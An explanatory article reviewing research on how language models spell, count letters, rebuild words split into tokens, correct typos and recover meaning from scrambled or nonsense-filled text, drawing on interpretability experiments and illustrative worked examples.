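A model's ability to spell a word is poor evidence that it can do anything else with the word's letters. *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024), a set of tests for letter knowledge, gave models with 7 to 132 billion parameters tasks such as adding a b after every e in a word, deleting a letter or swapping two. Each task also had a version that used words in place of letters, such as adding a word after every "the" in a sentence. A model that passes the word version has understood the instruction.

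The models spelled words very well, but many could not reliably say whether a word contained a given letter. Cohere's Command R+ scored 72.8 points lower at inserting letters than at inserting words. Most models also did no better than guessing when asked which of two words was closer in spelling to a third. This is surprising because correcting "gadren" seems to require the same comparison.

Uzan and Pinter (2025) ran a much larger test, *CharBench*, on seven models from 2023 and 2024. On average, the models counted a given letter in a word correctly 77.3 per cent of the time, but found the position of its last occurrence only 32.4 per cent of the time. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 89.5 per cent on counting and 63.1 per cent on position. Counting accuracy fell mainly with the length of the word and the number of times the letter occurred, and depended little on how the tokeniser split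 the word. Finding a letter's position was harder when the letter was inside a long token.

Newer models do better on familiar questions. Rabe and colleagues report in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that by November 2025, leading chatbots could count the r's in "strawberry", a question they had been famous for getting wrong. Slight variations, invented words and misspelled words could still produce wrong answers. These failures were selected examples, so they don't show how often the models erred, and they are weak evidence about models released since.

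### Why a model can recognise "gadren" and miscount its letters

One possible explanation is that the model has information about the letters but does not use it in its answer. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, found that Llama-3-8B spelled 94.4 per cent of tokens correctly. A probe could usually identify a token's first letter from its embedding but did worse on each later one. In the upper layers, while the model was writing out the word, the probe identified every letter almost perfectly. The model had already written the preceding letters by then, which makes the next one easier to guess, but the result suggests that a model works out much of a spelling only as it writes it.

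Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, distinguished the spelling information a model stores from the information that appears when a prompt asks about spelling. They placed words in a sentence that asked nothing and looked inside the model for information such as the word's last letter. All 16 models contained it, and roughly 70 per cent of it was already in the embeddings. Larger models did not reliably store more. When the prompt asked for the letter, further information appeared in the later layers at the point where the model had to answer, and the amount added increased with model size. Larger models may therefore be better at spelling questions because they make more use of the information they store, although the researchers could not identify how.

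*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) examined letter counting in models with two to nine billion parameters. The correct count was always one, two or three, and the models had to answer without writing out any steps. They scored close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing, and several answered "1" almost every time. Yet a probe could read the correct count from the hidden state at the end of the word more than 80 per cent of the time, even when the model's answer was wrong. The last layers then lowered the probability of the correct answer.

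The models do seem to have some information about letter counts, but the 80 per cent may overstate how much. A word with three of the same letter is usually long, so a probe can partly predict the count from the word's length. Acharya and colleagues found this problem in their own first counting test, where only 2 of the 16 models had more information about the count than such shortcuts provide. After they redesigned the test to remove the main shortcuts, 14 did, by smaller margins than the raw scores had suggested.

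Counting is also difficult for models when spelling isn't involved. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traces errors in counting repeated tokens to a failure to pass information to the right place inside the model. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, splitting words into single letters improved Llama-3.1-8B's counting only modestly.

Recognising a misspelled word is easier than counting its letters, because the model only has to find the most likely match. Suppose it has a 95 per cent chance of knowing each letter of a ten-letter word, independently. It will know all ten letters only 60 per cent of the time, but at least eight of them 99 per cent of the time. Eight letters are usually enough to identify an English word, especially in a sentence that already suggests it, whereas one wrong letter can make a count wrong. Predicting ordinary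 text also gives a model frequent practice in interpreting misspelled words but little in counting letters, because the words that follow depend on a word's meaning and very rarely on how many r's it contains.

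## How does a model rebuild a word from its pieces?

A model that knows the letters in each token must still work out which word the tokens spell together. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Meta's open model Llama-2-7B receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these tokens means north or east, so the model has to combine them before it can use the word.

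Researchers call this process detokenisation. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to a 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues, who found neurons (the small units in the feed-forward part of a layer) that responded to "Libertarian" even though the model received the word as two tokens.

### From several tokens to one hidden state

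Suppose a model receives "garden" as "gar" and "den". The hidden state for "den" starts as that token's embedding, which may relate more to animal dens than to gardens. In an early layer, attention adds information from "gar". The feed-forward part then moves the combined state towards the hidden state that the single token "garden" would have had. Later layers can use the hidden state at "den" as if it represented the whole word.

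The model assembles the word at its last piece because attention only carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. At "gar", the later pieces aren't available yet, so the word could still be "garlic" or "garment".

Kamoda and colleagues found signs of the attention step in GPT-2's weights, without running the model on any text. In the first layer, they separated the effects of a token's position and its identity. Position made attention favour nearby tokens, while identity made some attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, favour earlier tokens that form a word or name with the current one. In one head, the highest-scoring earlier token for "tarian" was "Liber", and in another, the highest for "Jackson" was "Peter".

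Kaplan and colleagues measured attention while Llama-2-7B read 5,571 two-token words in Wikipedia articles. In layers 1 and 2 (counting from zero), the second token of a word attended more to the first than a single-token word did to the token before it. In layers 3 to 17, it attended less. Feucht and colleagues found that the hidden state at the end of a multi-token word rapidly loses information about the word's individual tokens in the early layers. We would expect both results if the model gathers the pieces early and then works with the whole word.

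### Looking for the word inside the model

A hidden state in Llama-2-7B is a list of 4,096 numbers, so researchers need a way to tell which word it represents. One method, the logit lens, compares a hidden state from any layer with every entry in the model's vocabulary and lists the closest matches. These usually show which token the model is about to write. Kaplan and colleagues wanted to identify the word the model had just read, so they compared the hidden states with the table of input embeddings instead.

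The researchers used the logit lens to test misspelled words and correctly spelled single-token words that they split artificially. The logit lens cannot find a word such as "unhappiness", because it has no single entry in the vocabulary. For these words, the researchers used a method called Patchscopes. They copied the last token's hidden state into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice, and checked whether it wrote the original word. The table shows how often they recovered the original word from Llama-2-7B.

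| Type of word | Example | Best single layer | At least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, artificially split | ca + ts | over 80% | 93.2% |
| One token, misspelled | de + vel + p + oment | about 40% | 66% |
| Normally several tokens | un + h + appiness | 64% | 77.4% |

The gap between 93.2 and 66 per cent suggests that changed letters make a word considerably harder to recover than unfamiliar splits alone do. The researchers did not match the two groups for the number of pieces, so a difference in that number may account for part of the gap. Newer models, including Llama-3-8B, recovered more of the misspelled words. The last column is based on a lenient test, because a word counts as recovered even if its hidden state matches in only one of 32 layers.

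The model never correctly repeated the remaining 22.6 per cent of naturally multi-token words. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", a store of words larger than the tokeniser's vocabulary. But repeating a word from a copied hidden state is an unusual task, and a model could fail at it even if it had understood the word in the original sentence.

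Another experiment gives better evidence that the model has learned which combinations of tokens are words. The researchers made nonsense words by shuffling the tokens of 10,000 real ones, while keeping beginnings at the beginning and endings at the end. They then trained a probe to tell real words from nonsense using the hidden state of the last token. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first layers but reached 89 per cent at layer 13. With the second-to-last token, accuracy was only 61 per cent. The probe's mistakes included classifying the rare word "Unitarianism" as nonsense and "nonwith" as a word.

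### Does the model use the rebuilt word?

A hidden state could resemble a word without affecting the model's answer. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B for the capitals of countries whose names they had split into two tokens. It answered 88 per cent correctly, compared with 95 per cent when the names were intact. They then removed the feed-forward outputs that the logit lens matched to the country's name, found in only about 5 per cent of layers, and accuracy fell to 41 per cent. Removing the same number of randomly chosen outputs reduced it only to 74 per cent, so the model seems to rely on the rebuilt name.

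Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, reached a similar conclusion with text split into single characters. They tested Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B on multiple-choice questions. At each character's position, they subtracted the part of the hidden state that pointed towards the whole word. Doing this from the early layers onwards reduced accuracy substantially, but starting in later layers made little difference, apparently because the model had already used the word by then.

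In the same study, blocking early-layer attention between characters of the same word reduced both word recovery and accuracy. This supports the idea that the model needs attention to gather the pieces.

However, the number of words researchers can find inside a model is a poor guide to how well it handles obfuscated text. On an easy science test, Yang and colleagues recovered at most 54 per cent of the original tokens from Qwen, yet its accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. They recovered 70 per cent from Llama, whose accuracy fell by 35.8 points. Llama recovered many of its words only in later layers, which may be too late to help. Qwen may represent some words in a form the method doesn't detect.

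### Two ways to split "advanced"

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) examines why a model rebuilds a word from some pieces but not from others. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B thousands of common English words without surrounding sentences, each once as a single token and once artificially split into two. They then compared the hidden states at the end of the word in the second-to-last layer. Their measure, canonicity, is close to 1 when the split word ends up with nearly the same hidden state as the intact one.

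Canonicity also predicts whether the model will continue a split word as it would the intact word. The model's most likely next token was the same as for the intact word 78 per cent of the time among the fifth of splits with the highest scores, compared with 24 per cent among the lowest fifth.

When the researchers split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted continuations such as "technology", much as it did after the intact word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", the predictions included "raft" and "iet", apparently because the model treated the "d" as the start of a new word, such as "draft" or "diet".

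A person would probably find "advance" and "d" the easier split, because it keeps a familiar word whole. Similarly, the model rebuilds "shown" from "sh" and "own" but not from "show" and "n". A split can also fail without leaving a single letter at the end. The model rebuilds "cried" from "c" and "ried" but not from "cr" and "ied". The researchers chose these extreme cases to illustrate the problem, and a surrounding sentence might make some of them easier.

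### Swapping parts between two runs

Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to find out which parts of the model rebuild the word. In this method, researchers run a model on one input and save the numbers that one component produces. They run the model again on another input, replace that component's numbers with the saved ones, and let the model finish. If the output moves towards the first input's output, the component carries information that affects the result.

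The choice of inputs made this especially informative. Busigin and Pinter paired words that shared one token, where the model rebuilt one word successfully and failed with the other:

| Shared token | Successful split | Failed split | Where the difference must arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or | err + or | Information that attention brings from the first token |
| First | fo + lder | fo + od | How the model processes the last token |

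The researchers measured how much of the gap between the failed and successful runs each swap closed. A score of 0 per cent means the swap had no effect, and 100 per cent means it brought the failed run as close to the successful word as the successful run was.

In 6,409 pairs that shared the last token, swapping the attention output at layer 1 closed 53 per cent of the gap, more than swapping any other single component. Inserting numbers from "poor" in this way made the model's final hidden state for "error" resemble "poor". In 6,254 pairs that shared the first token, the same swap closed only 1 per cent, but swapping layer 1's feed-forward output closed 53 per cent. The two 53 per cent figures match by coincidence and come from different pairs, so they are not shares of one total. Together, the results are strong evidence that attention delivers information about the earlier piece and the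 feed-forward part combines it with the last one.

Attention also carries information between ordinary words, so the researchers repeated the swap with phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure suitable for both cases, the swap closed 50.8 per cent of the gap for split words and 6.2 per cent for phrases. It also increased how often the model chose the token that would follow the other word in the pair, from 3.5 to 27.6 per cent of the time. Swapping in numbers from an unrelated word raised this only to 3.9 per cent.

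Three attention heads produced most of the effect, but their output pointed only very slightly towards the embedding of the whole word. The feed-forward part had to do much of the remaining rebuilding. Switching it off at layer 1 lowered average canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78. Switching it off at layer 0 did similar damage, so layer 1 is important but does not rebuild the word alone.

### Longer words and other models

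A model needs more layers to rebuild a word split into more pieces, but the increase per piece soon becomes small. Busigin and Pinter found that the hidden state at the last token contained enough information to close 80 per cent of the gap by layer 2 for words in two pieces, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six. The middle pieces help by passing on information from the first. When the researchers replaced the hidden states of all the middle pieces in five-piece words with those from a failed run, canonicity fell by up to 21 per cent. A model probably needs extra layers for many misspelled words too.

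The researchers found the same two stages in twelve open models from eight families, with 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. The number of layers needed varied with how a model represents position. Six models, including Llama-2-7B, use a method that gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, and all six reached the 80 per cent mark for two-piece words by layer 3. Five older models, including two versions of GPT-2, learn a separate set of numbers for each position and reached the mark between layers 5 and 10. The remaining model, BLOOM, uses a third method and reached it at layer 5.

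Not all models rebuild words in layer 1. Replacing the entire hidden state after layer 1 closed 60.5 per cent of the gap in Llama-2-7B but only 2.3 per cent in the GPT-2 models. Kamoda and colleagues showed that GPT-2's attention already favours related neighbouring tokens in its first layer, but the model evidently needs many more layers to turn them into a word. Busigin and Pinter suggest that it must first determine which tokens are adjacent, but they haven't tested this explanation.

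### Predicting success from the early layers

If the model rebuilds words early, its early hidden states should indicate whether it has succeeded. Busigin and Pinter subtracted the average hidden state of failed splits from that of successful ones. They scored each new split by how far its hidden state lay along the resulting direction.

They report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen successful split scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. At layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, the AUROC was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. Across all twelve models, each measured at the depth appropriate to it, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

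These scores are impressive for such a simple test, but the researchers used only the most and least successful fifths of the splits, which are easier to classify than the three fifths in between. The test also shows only whether the model has rebuilt a word, not which word. Busigin and Pinter propose using it to detect tokenisation failures before the model writes its answer.

### Does the model look the word up or work it out?

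Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward step as retrieval from the inner lexicon. In their account, attention gathers enough information from the pieces to find a stored word. Busigin and Pinter describe the step as a continuous transformation that calculates a representation from whatever it receives. The difference matters for damaged text because a lookup might fail completely when the pieces don't match a stored entry, while a calculation could still produce something close to the right word.

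For their main evidence, Busigin and Pinter multiplied the feed-forward output at layer 1 by factors between 0 and 4. Canonicity increased smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 as the factor rose from 0 to 1, then declined at higher factors. They argue that the lack of a sudden jump rules out a discrete lookup.

This argument is weaker than it appears, because the researchers changed the strength of the output after the feed-forward part had produced it. If that output were a stored representation of "garden", adding half of it would also move the hidden state only part of the way towards "garden". A more direct test would be to change the input gradually, for example by blending the information from "err" into that from "po", and check whether the output changes gradually or jumps from one word to another.

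The failed splits are a better reason to doubt a simple lookup. Llama-2-7B has surely learned the word "food", but it rebuilds it poorly from "fo" and "od". A lexicon could explain this only if some combinations of pieces led to the stored word and others didn't.

There is also good evidence that the model stores knowledge about particular words, since it can distinguish real words from nonsense made of similar pieces. In Kaplan and colleagues' typo experiment, the feed-forward outputs matched the correctly spelled word a few layers before the hidden states did. In another test, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" before the ending and removed the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word. The share of words they could recover fell from 85 to 18 per cent, while removing random outputs made almost no difference. Some of this drop is to be expected, because they removed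 the outputs that most resembled the word and then measured how much the hidden state resembled it. The test with capital cities avoids this problem by measuring the model's answers.

The two accounts are also more similar than their names suggest. Kaplan and colleagues call the lexicon "soft", meaning that the model combines several stored patterns to represent a word and may retrieve that word in more than one layer. Such a process could respond gradually to changes in its input and still depend on memory.

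The balance between memory and calculation may differ between models. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested whether the hidden states of two word pieces, each run through a model separately, add up to the hidden state of the whole word. Before comparing the sums with the whole words, they aligned the two sets of hidden states using a rotation learned from other words. The sums matched well at all depths in Gemma 2 and Cohere's Aya Expanse, and until the later layers in Falcon and Qwen2.5. In Llama 3 and 3.1, they matched only moderately well for the embeddings and hardly at all after that.

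When the pieces went through the model together, the sums matched much better in the middle layers of the Llama models. Peng and colleagues think this may mean Llama relies more on memorised combinations. If so, studies of Llama could overstate the role of memory in other models, although the team did not test Llama-2-7B itself. In all six models, addition worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", than for words the team classed as indivisible roots, such as "progress".

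The evidence suggests that the model's feed-forward part combines calculation with learned knowledge of particular words to produce a word's representation. It does not support a literal dictionary with one entry per word, but it also does not show that the model works without stored words.

Busigin and Pinter also tested only English words that have a single token, because they needed the intact word's hidden state for comparison. This excludes most rare words, technical terms and names, which the tokeniser always splits. Kaplan and colleagues did test such words, along with misspelled ones, but only in four open models with six to eight billion parameters. Outside researchers generally can't run these experiments on the leading commercial models, because they have no access to the hidden states.

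### Neurons that respond to typos

To rebuild a misspelled word, a model must correct the error as well as combine the pieces. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for neurons and attention heads that specialise in correcting such errors. They studied ten Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan", and the researchers used only definitions that each model answered correctly when there were no typos.

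Researchers inserted a random letter or digit into an important word, so that "young" might become "youneg". Because a typo can also change how a word is split into tokens, they made a version with the correct letters split into the same number of tokens as the typo, such as "y" and "oung". They then calculated how much more active each neuron was for the typo than for either correctly spelled version. They called the 0.5 per cent of neurons with the largest difference "typo neurons".

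The researchers then set the output of these neurons to zero and, for comparison, did the same to an equal number of random neurons. The table shows accuracy for four of the models. With all neurons working, accuracy on clean text was 100 per cent because of how the researchers chose the definitions.

| Model | Typo text, all neurons | Typo text, random off | Typo text, typo neurons off | Clean text, random off | Clean text, typo neurons off |
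|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 87% | 73% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | 94% | 91% | 98% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 93% | 80% | 99% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96% | 96% | 85% | 99% | 93% |

In every model, switching off the typo neurons did more harm than switching off random ones. But it also reduced accuracy on clean text. Only three of the ten models, all versions of Qwen, lost more points of accuracy on text with a typo than on clean text. The neurons therefore do more than handle typos, and Tsuji and colleagues suggest that they also help to process grammar and word structure.

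The results for attention heads are less clear. The researchers selected the 1.5 per cent of heads whose attention changed most when the text contained a typo. Most of the strongest changes spread attention more widely over the text. Switching off the selected heads in Gemma 2 27B reduced accuracy on typos from 95 to 67 per cent, but switching off random heads reduced it to 33 per cent. In the smallest Gemma model, however, the selected heads mattered slightly more than random ones. In the Llama models, switching off either group left accuracy at 18 per cent or less, so comparing them means little. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so a different random selection might have changed the results.

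A neuron may respond strongly to a typo because it is helping to correct the word or because the typo has disrupted its normal function. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between these cases. One attention head they examined in Gemma 2 9B normally responded to sentence boundaries, and the typo seemed only to disrupt it.

When the Gemma models answered a definition correctly despite a typo, they had more active typo neurons in the early middle layers (roughly 20 to 40 per cent of the way through the model) than when the typo caused a wrong answer. Earlier research associates these layers with combining information from the whole text, so the neurons there may help the model use the rest of the definition to identify the damaged word.

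## How much does the surrounding text reveal about a damaged word?

In the question "When should I water the roses in my gadren?", both the letters of the last word and the words "water" and "roses" suggest "garden". Context helps more when the other words strongly predict the damaged one and when its letters could fit several words.

### Learning a word from its neighbours

The linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954 that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an idea now known as the distributional hypothesis. In 1957, the linguist J. R. Firth wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Their work led to distributional semantics, the study of word meaning through the contexts in which words occur.

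In their paper on tokens, Zimmerman and colleagues describe two ways of using such contexts. A program can record which words occur near "garden", such as "watered" and "weeds". It can also record which words have the same neighbours as "garden", such as "lawn" and "allotment". The first record helps predict a missing word from the words around it. The second lets a program apply what it has learned about one word to similar words.

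A standard measure of how strongly two words attract each other is pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

Here P(w) is the probability that a randomly chosen sentence contains the word w, P(c) is the same for the word c, and P(w, c) is the probability that it contains both. Suppose that, in a collection of one million sentences, 1,000 contain "garden" and 500 contain "watered". If the two words occurred independently, we would expect 0.5 sentences to contain both. If 64 sentences contain both, that is 128 times as many as expected. Since 128 is 2 to the power of 7, the PMI is 7. If 2,000 sentences contain "danger" and one of them also contains "watered", that is exactly the number expected by chance, so the PMI is 0. These counts are invented, but real collections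 show the same kind of contrast.

Counting works well for pairs of words but not for whole contexts, because most long sentences occur only once in any collection. A language model avoids this problem by learning to estimate probabilities for contexts it has never seen. During training, it predicts the next token of a real text, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The connection with PMI is exact. Since P(w, c) equals P(w | c) × P(c), where P(w | c) means the probability of w given c, we can rewrite the formula as:

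PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w | c) / P(w) ]

In this version, c can be all the text before the word. A model that predicts well after "She watered the" has in effect learned how much those three words together raise the probability of "garden". Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that language models can know only as much about meaning as such patterns can convey.

In "My gadren needs more water", the hidden state at "gadren" contains no information from "water", because attention only carries information forward. The model can still combine both words by the time it starts its answer.

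### Combining spelling and context

The noisy-channel rule combines the evidence from a word's letters with the evidence from its context. It takes its name from communication engineering, where a message may arrive distorted after passing through a channel such as a bad telephone line. Here, the intended word is the message and the damaged form is what arrives:

P(word | form, context) ∝ P(form | word) × P(word | context)

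The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is the probability that someone who meant this word would produce these letters. The second is the probability of the word in this context before the reader sees its letters. A reader multiplies the two for every candidate word, then scales the products so they add up to 1. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if the damage depends only on the intended word.

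For example, the letters a, d, e, g, n and r spell "garden", "danger", "gander" and "ranged". A program that shuffles six different letters at random can put them in 720 orders, all equally likely. It therefore produces "nedrag" with a probability of 1 in 720, whichever of the four words it started from. The form rules out every word with different letters, but it doesn't favour any of these four, so the context has to decide between them. The probabilities in this table are illustrative:

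| Word | After "She watered the" | With the letters known | After "The guard sensed the" | With the letters known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garden | 9.90% | 99.0% | 0.10% | 2.5% |
| danger | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3.80% | 95.0% |
| gander | 0.06% | 0.6% | 0.06% | 1.5% |
| ranged | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.04% | 1.0% |

A reader who has seen only "She watered the" gives "garden" a probability of less than 10 per cent, because people also water lawns, horses and tomatoes. The letters of the damaged word rule out those alternatives and raise the probability of "garden" to 99 per cent, though neither the letters nor the context would have been enough alone.

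Context matters less when the typo is milder. "Gadren" differs from "garden" by one swap of neighbouring letters, while turning "danger" into "gadren" takes several changes. In "The guard sensed the gadren", the context favours "danger" by 38 to 1. But if a writer is 10,000 times as likely to type "gadren" when they mean "garden" as when they mean "danger", then "garden" is still the more likely word, by about 260 to 1.

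By contrast, when someone replaces a word with random nonsense such as "frandle", the reader has only the context to go on. The nonsense is equally likely to replace any word, so the first factor is the same for every candidate.

The rule describes which conclusion the evidence supports, not how a model reaches it. A model's attention and feed-forward layers may rebuild the word from its pieces and reach much the same conclusion without calculating the two factors separately.

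### Passages with nonsense in place of the content words

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) tested how much models can recover when the letters of the important words give no clue to their meaning. They replaced most or all of the content words in a text with nonsense and asked a model to translate the result into normal English. They call such text "Jabberwockified", after Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They kept words such as "the", "into" and "his", along with numbers, punctuation and many word endings.

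One test sentence was "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". On its own, it could mean that he ate a toasted bagel or bought a used book. When it appeared in a longer passage that was also mostly nonsense, models translated it as "He dragged a spare chair". The original, from an unpublished text, was "He dragged a second chair".

Numbers left intact in a nonsense text probably help a model recover the damaged words around them. In one example, the original was a new article about the Pittsburgh Steelers acquiring an American football player named Smith from the Dolphins. The nonsense version kept the numbers, including "88 plonges for 884 spelchs". Google's Gemini correctly translated this as 88 receptions for 884 yards, presumably because those numbers, in that kind of phrase, are typical of football reports. It also worked out that Smith was getting a one-year, $12 million deal.

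But Gemini named the teams as the Giants and the Eagles. It also turned the article's complaint about seven years of "relative mediocrity" into a reference to earlier seasons of "steady growth", which is nearly the opposite. The words "good" and "bad" fit the same sentences, so a reader who has only the grammar and the topic may easily choose the wrong one.

The third example was a Reddit post about whether ontbijtspek, a Dutch breakfast bacon, is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 translated the post twice, the second time with one word, "Netherlands", restored.

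| Detail | Original | All content words replaced | "Netherlands" restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Netherlands | United States | Netherlands |
| Food | Breakfast bacon | MSG, a flavour enhancer | Smoked beef |
| Sold next to | Sandwich meats | Stir-fry seasonings | Sandwich meats |
| Writer searched in | English and Dutch | Google and Wikipedia | English and Dutch |
| Reason for doubt | Label says to heat it thoroughly | Conflicting articles about MSG | Wikipedia calls it raw beef |

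Even the first translation recovered the general situation, in which someone buys a food, tastes it at home and then cannot find out whether it's safe. Restoring "Netherlands" then improved the guesses about several other words. In the noisy-channel rule, it changed the second factor for every remaining nonsense word. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas call the beef the only substantive difference that remained. That is a little generous, since the second translation also lost the instruction to heat the food, which matters to someone asking whether to eat it raw.

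### Results for 150 passages

These few striking translations cannot show how often models succeed. Much of the promised fuller data appeared in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language* (Lupyan and Yang, 2026; revised May 2026), which reports results for 150 passages, 50 each from podcasts, screenplays and fiction. A full comparison of different models is still to come.

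The researchers used a program to replace the stem of each content word with an English-like invented word, keeping the original ending. They chose invented words that resembled few real ones and used the same replacement for a word throughout a passage. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then translated the passages. To score each translation, the researchers used a separate model to convert it and the original into lists of numbers, then measured how similar the two lists were, with 1 meaning identical. They also compared each translation with an unrelated passage of the same genre.

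The average similarity was 0.59, against 0.43 for the unrelated passages. Individual scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.99, so some passages were hardly recovered at all. The translations contain information about the particular passage and not just its genre, but an average of 0.59 doesn't mean the model recovered 59 per cent of the meaning.

One of the paper's examples helps explain what the scores mean. The original sentence describes an old mare grazing in a sunny hillside pasture. Given only the damaged version of that sentence, GPT-5.1 wrote about a woman pacing in a small room, which scored 0.37. Given a longer passage, it wrote about a young person playing near a path, which scored 0.64 even though the horse, the grazing and the hillside were all missing. Scores for single sentences may not be comparable with scores for whole passages. Lupyan and Yang also acknowledge that, in the middle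 of the range, a translation with the right gist but few correct details can score about the same as one with the wrong gist and some correct details.

The model's memory of the original text explains some of the best results. The highest score, 0.99, was for a passage from *Great Expectations*, in which the model recovered the surname Pirrip. To test the effect of memory, the researchers compared nine texts that were in OpenAI's training data with nine unpublished student essays on matching topics. The texts from the training data averaged 0.69 and the essays 0.61. The difference was not statistically significant, but nine pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

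A model can also recognise the subject of an essay it has never seen. One essay began by introducing Chow Mo-wan, who moves into an apartment with his wife. In the version the model received, all these content words, including the name, were nonsense, yet its translation called the man Chow. The model couldn't have worked out the surname from grammar, so it had almost certainly recognised a film it had read about elsewhere, which then helped it with the rest. The essay scored 0.92, one of the best results for an unpublished text.

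Common words were easier to recover than rare ones, and words repeated within a passage were easier than those that occurred once. The ten best-translated words included "thank", "think", "know", "want" and "tell", while nouns and foreign words were among the hardest. This pattern limits what context alone can reveal, because a text's subject often depends on its less common nouns.

Translations became worse when Lupyan and Yang also removed auxiliary verbs such as "can" and "must", prepositions, most of the punctuation, or capitals and numbers. Replacing every content word with "BLANK" hides which words are repeated, but surprisingly it made no difference on average, although the results varied more. They tried this on a passage about federal courts stopping Massachusetts from requiring extra information on hearing-aid labels. A Gemini model correctly translated the main point about federal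 and state law and even named Massachusetts, but it wrote about cigarette packets instead of hearing aids. The name probably came from the model's knowledge of real legal disputes, or of the passage itself.

GPT-5.1's instructions told it that the words were nonsense and asked for specific translations instead of "something" or "someone", which may have encouraged it to invent details. The instructions also made the task different from answering an ordinary damaged prompt, where nobody tells the model what has happened to the text.

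Only reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, succeeded at the task. Instruction-tuned models without reasoning training did it badly, and base models could not do it. Reasoning models can propose a topic, try it on several sentences and revise it, which a model that has to fill in each word as it reads cannot do.

### Scrambled words with and without a sentence

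In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that context made very little difference to how models process scrambled words. They studied instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, using 7,556 samples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test based on Wikipedia passages. Each sample had a target word of at least ten letters that was normally a single token.

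The researchers varied the word and its context separately. They scrambled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the word's inner letters, leaving the first and last in place. "Relationship" became "relatinioshp" when half of its ten inner letters were scrambled. They also kept 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the surrounding words and replaced the rest with underscores. Combining the five levels of each gave 25 conditions.

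Their score compares two hidden states at the same layer. One belongs to the intact word and the other to the last token of the scrambled word, where a model normally assembles the whole word. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists of numbers:

score = (x · y) / (‖x‖ × ‖y‖)

Here x and y are the two hidden states. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. Hidden states that point in the same direction score 1, and those at right angles score 0. To check that the score was meaningful, the researchers compared different versions of the same word. When one version was much more scrambled than another, it almost always had a lower score and a larger effect on what the model predicted next.

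The final score was close to 1 with a quarter of the inner letters scrambled and about 0.5 with all of them scrambled. Changing the amount of context had hardly any effect, apart from a slight drop when the researchers removed all the context from lightly scrambled words. For fully scrambled words, the 3-billion-parameter model's curve was nearly the same with no context as with a complete passage.

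A score of 0.5 shows that recovery was incomplete, but it's hard to say by how much because Wei and colleagues don't report a score for pairs of unrelated words, which would show what complete failure looks like. The 0.5 also can't be compared with the average of 0.59 for the Jabberwockified passages, which measures the similarity of whole texts and is calculated from a different model's numbers.

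For heavily scrambled words, the largest model's score rose in the earlier layers and then fell in the later ones, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. The researchers suggest that the large model comes to treat such a word as something unrelated to the original. Its later layers may instead have switched to predicting the next token. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

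The attention results are consistent with the scores. The more scrambled a word was, the more its last token attended to the word's own pieces, and this pattern remained when the researchers removed the context from the 3-billion-parameter model's input. Some attention heads specialised in attending to these pieces at every level of scrambling. Wei and colleagues contrast this with human readers, who rely more on context when they can't recognise a word by its letters.

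### Do the two findings conflict?

One set of experiments suggests that models can recover a good deal from context alone, and the other suggests that context hardly matters. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the words the researchers chose to test. Very few long words are anagrams of another word, and even fewer also share its first and last letters. Rearranging the inner letters of "relationship" produces no other common word, so a reader who makes full use of the letters can identify it without context.

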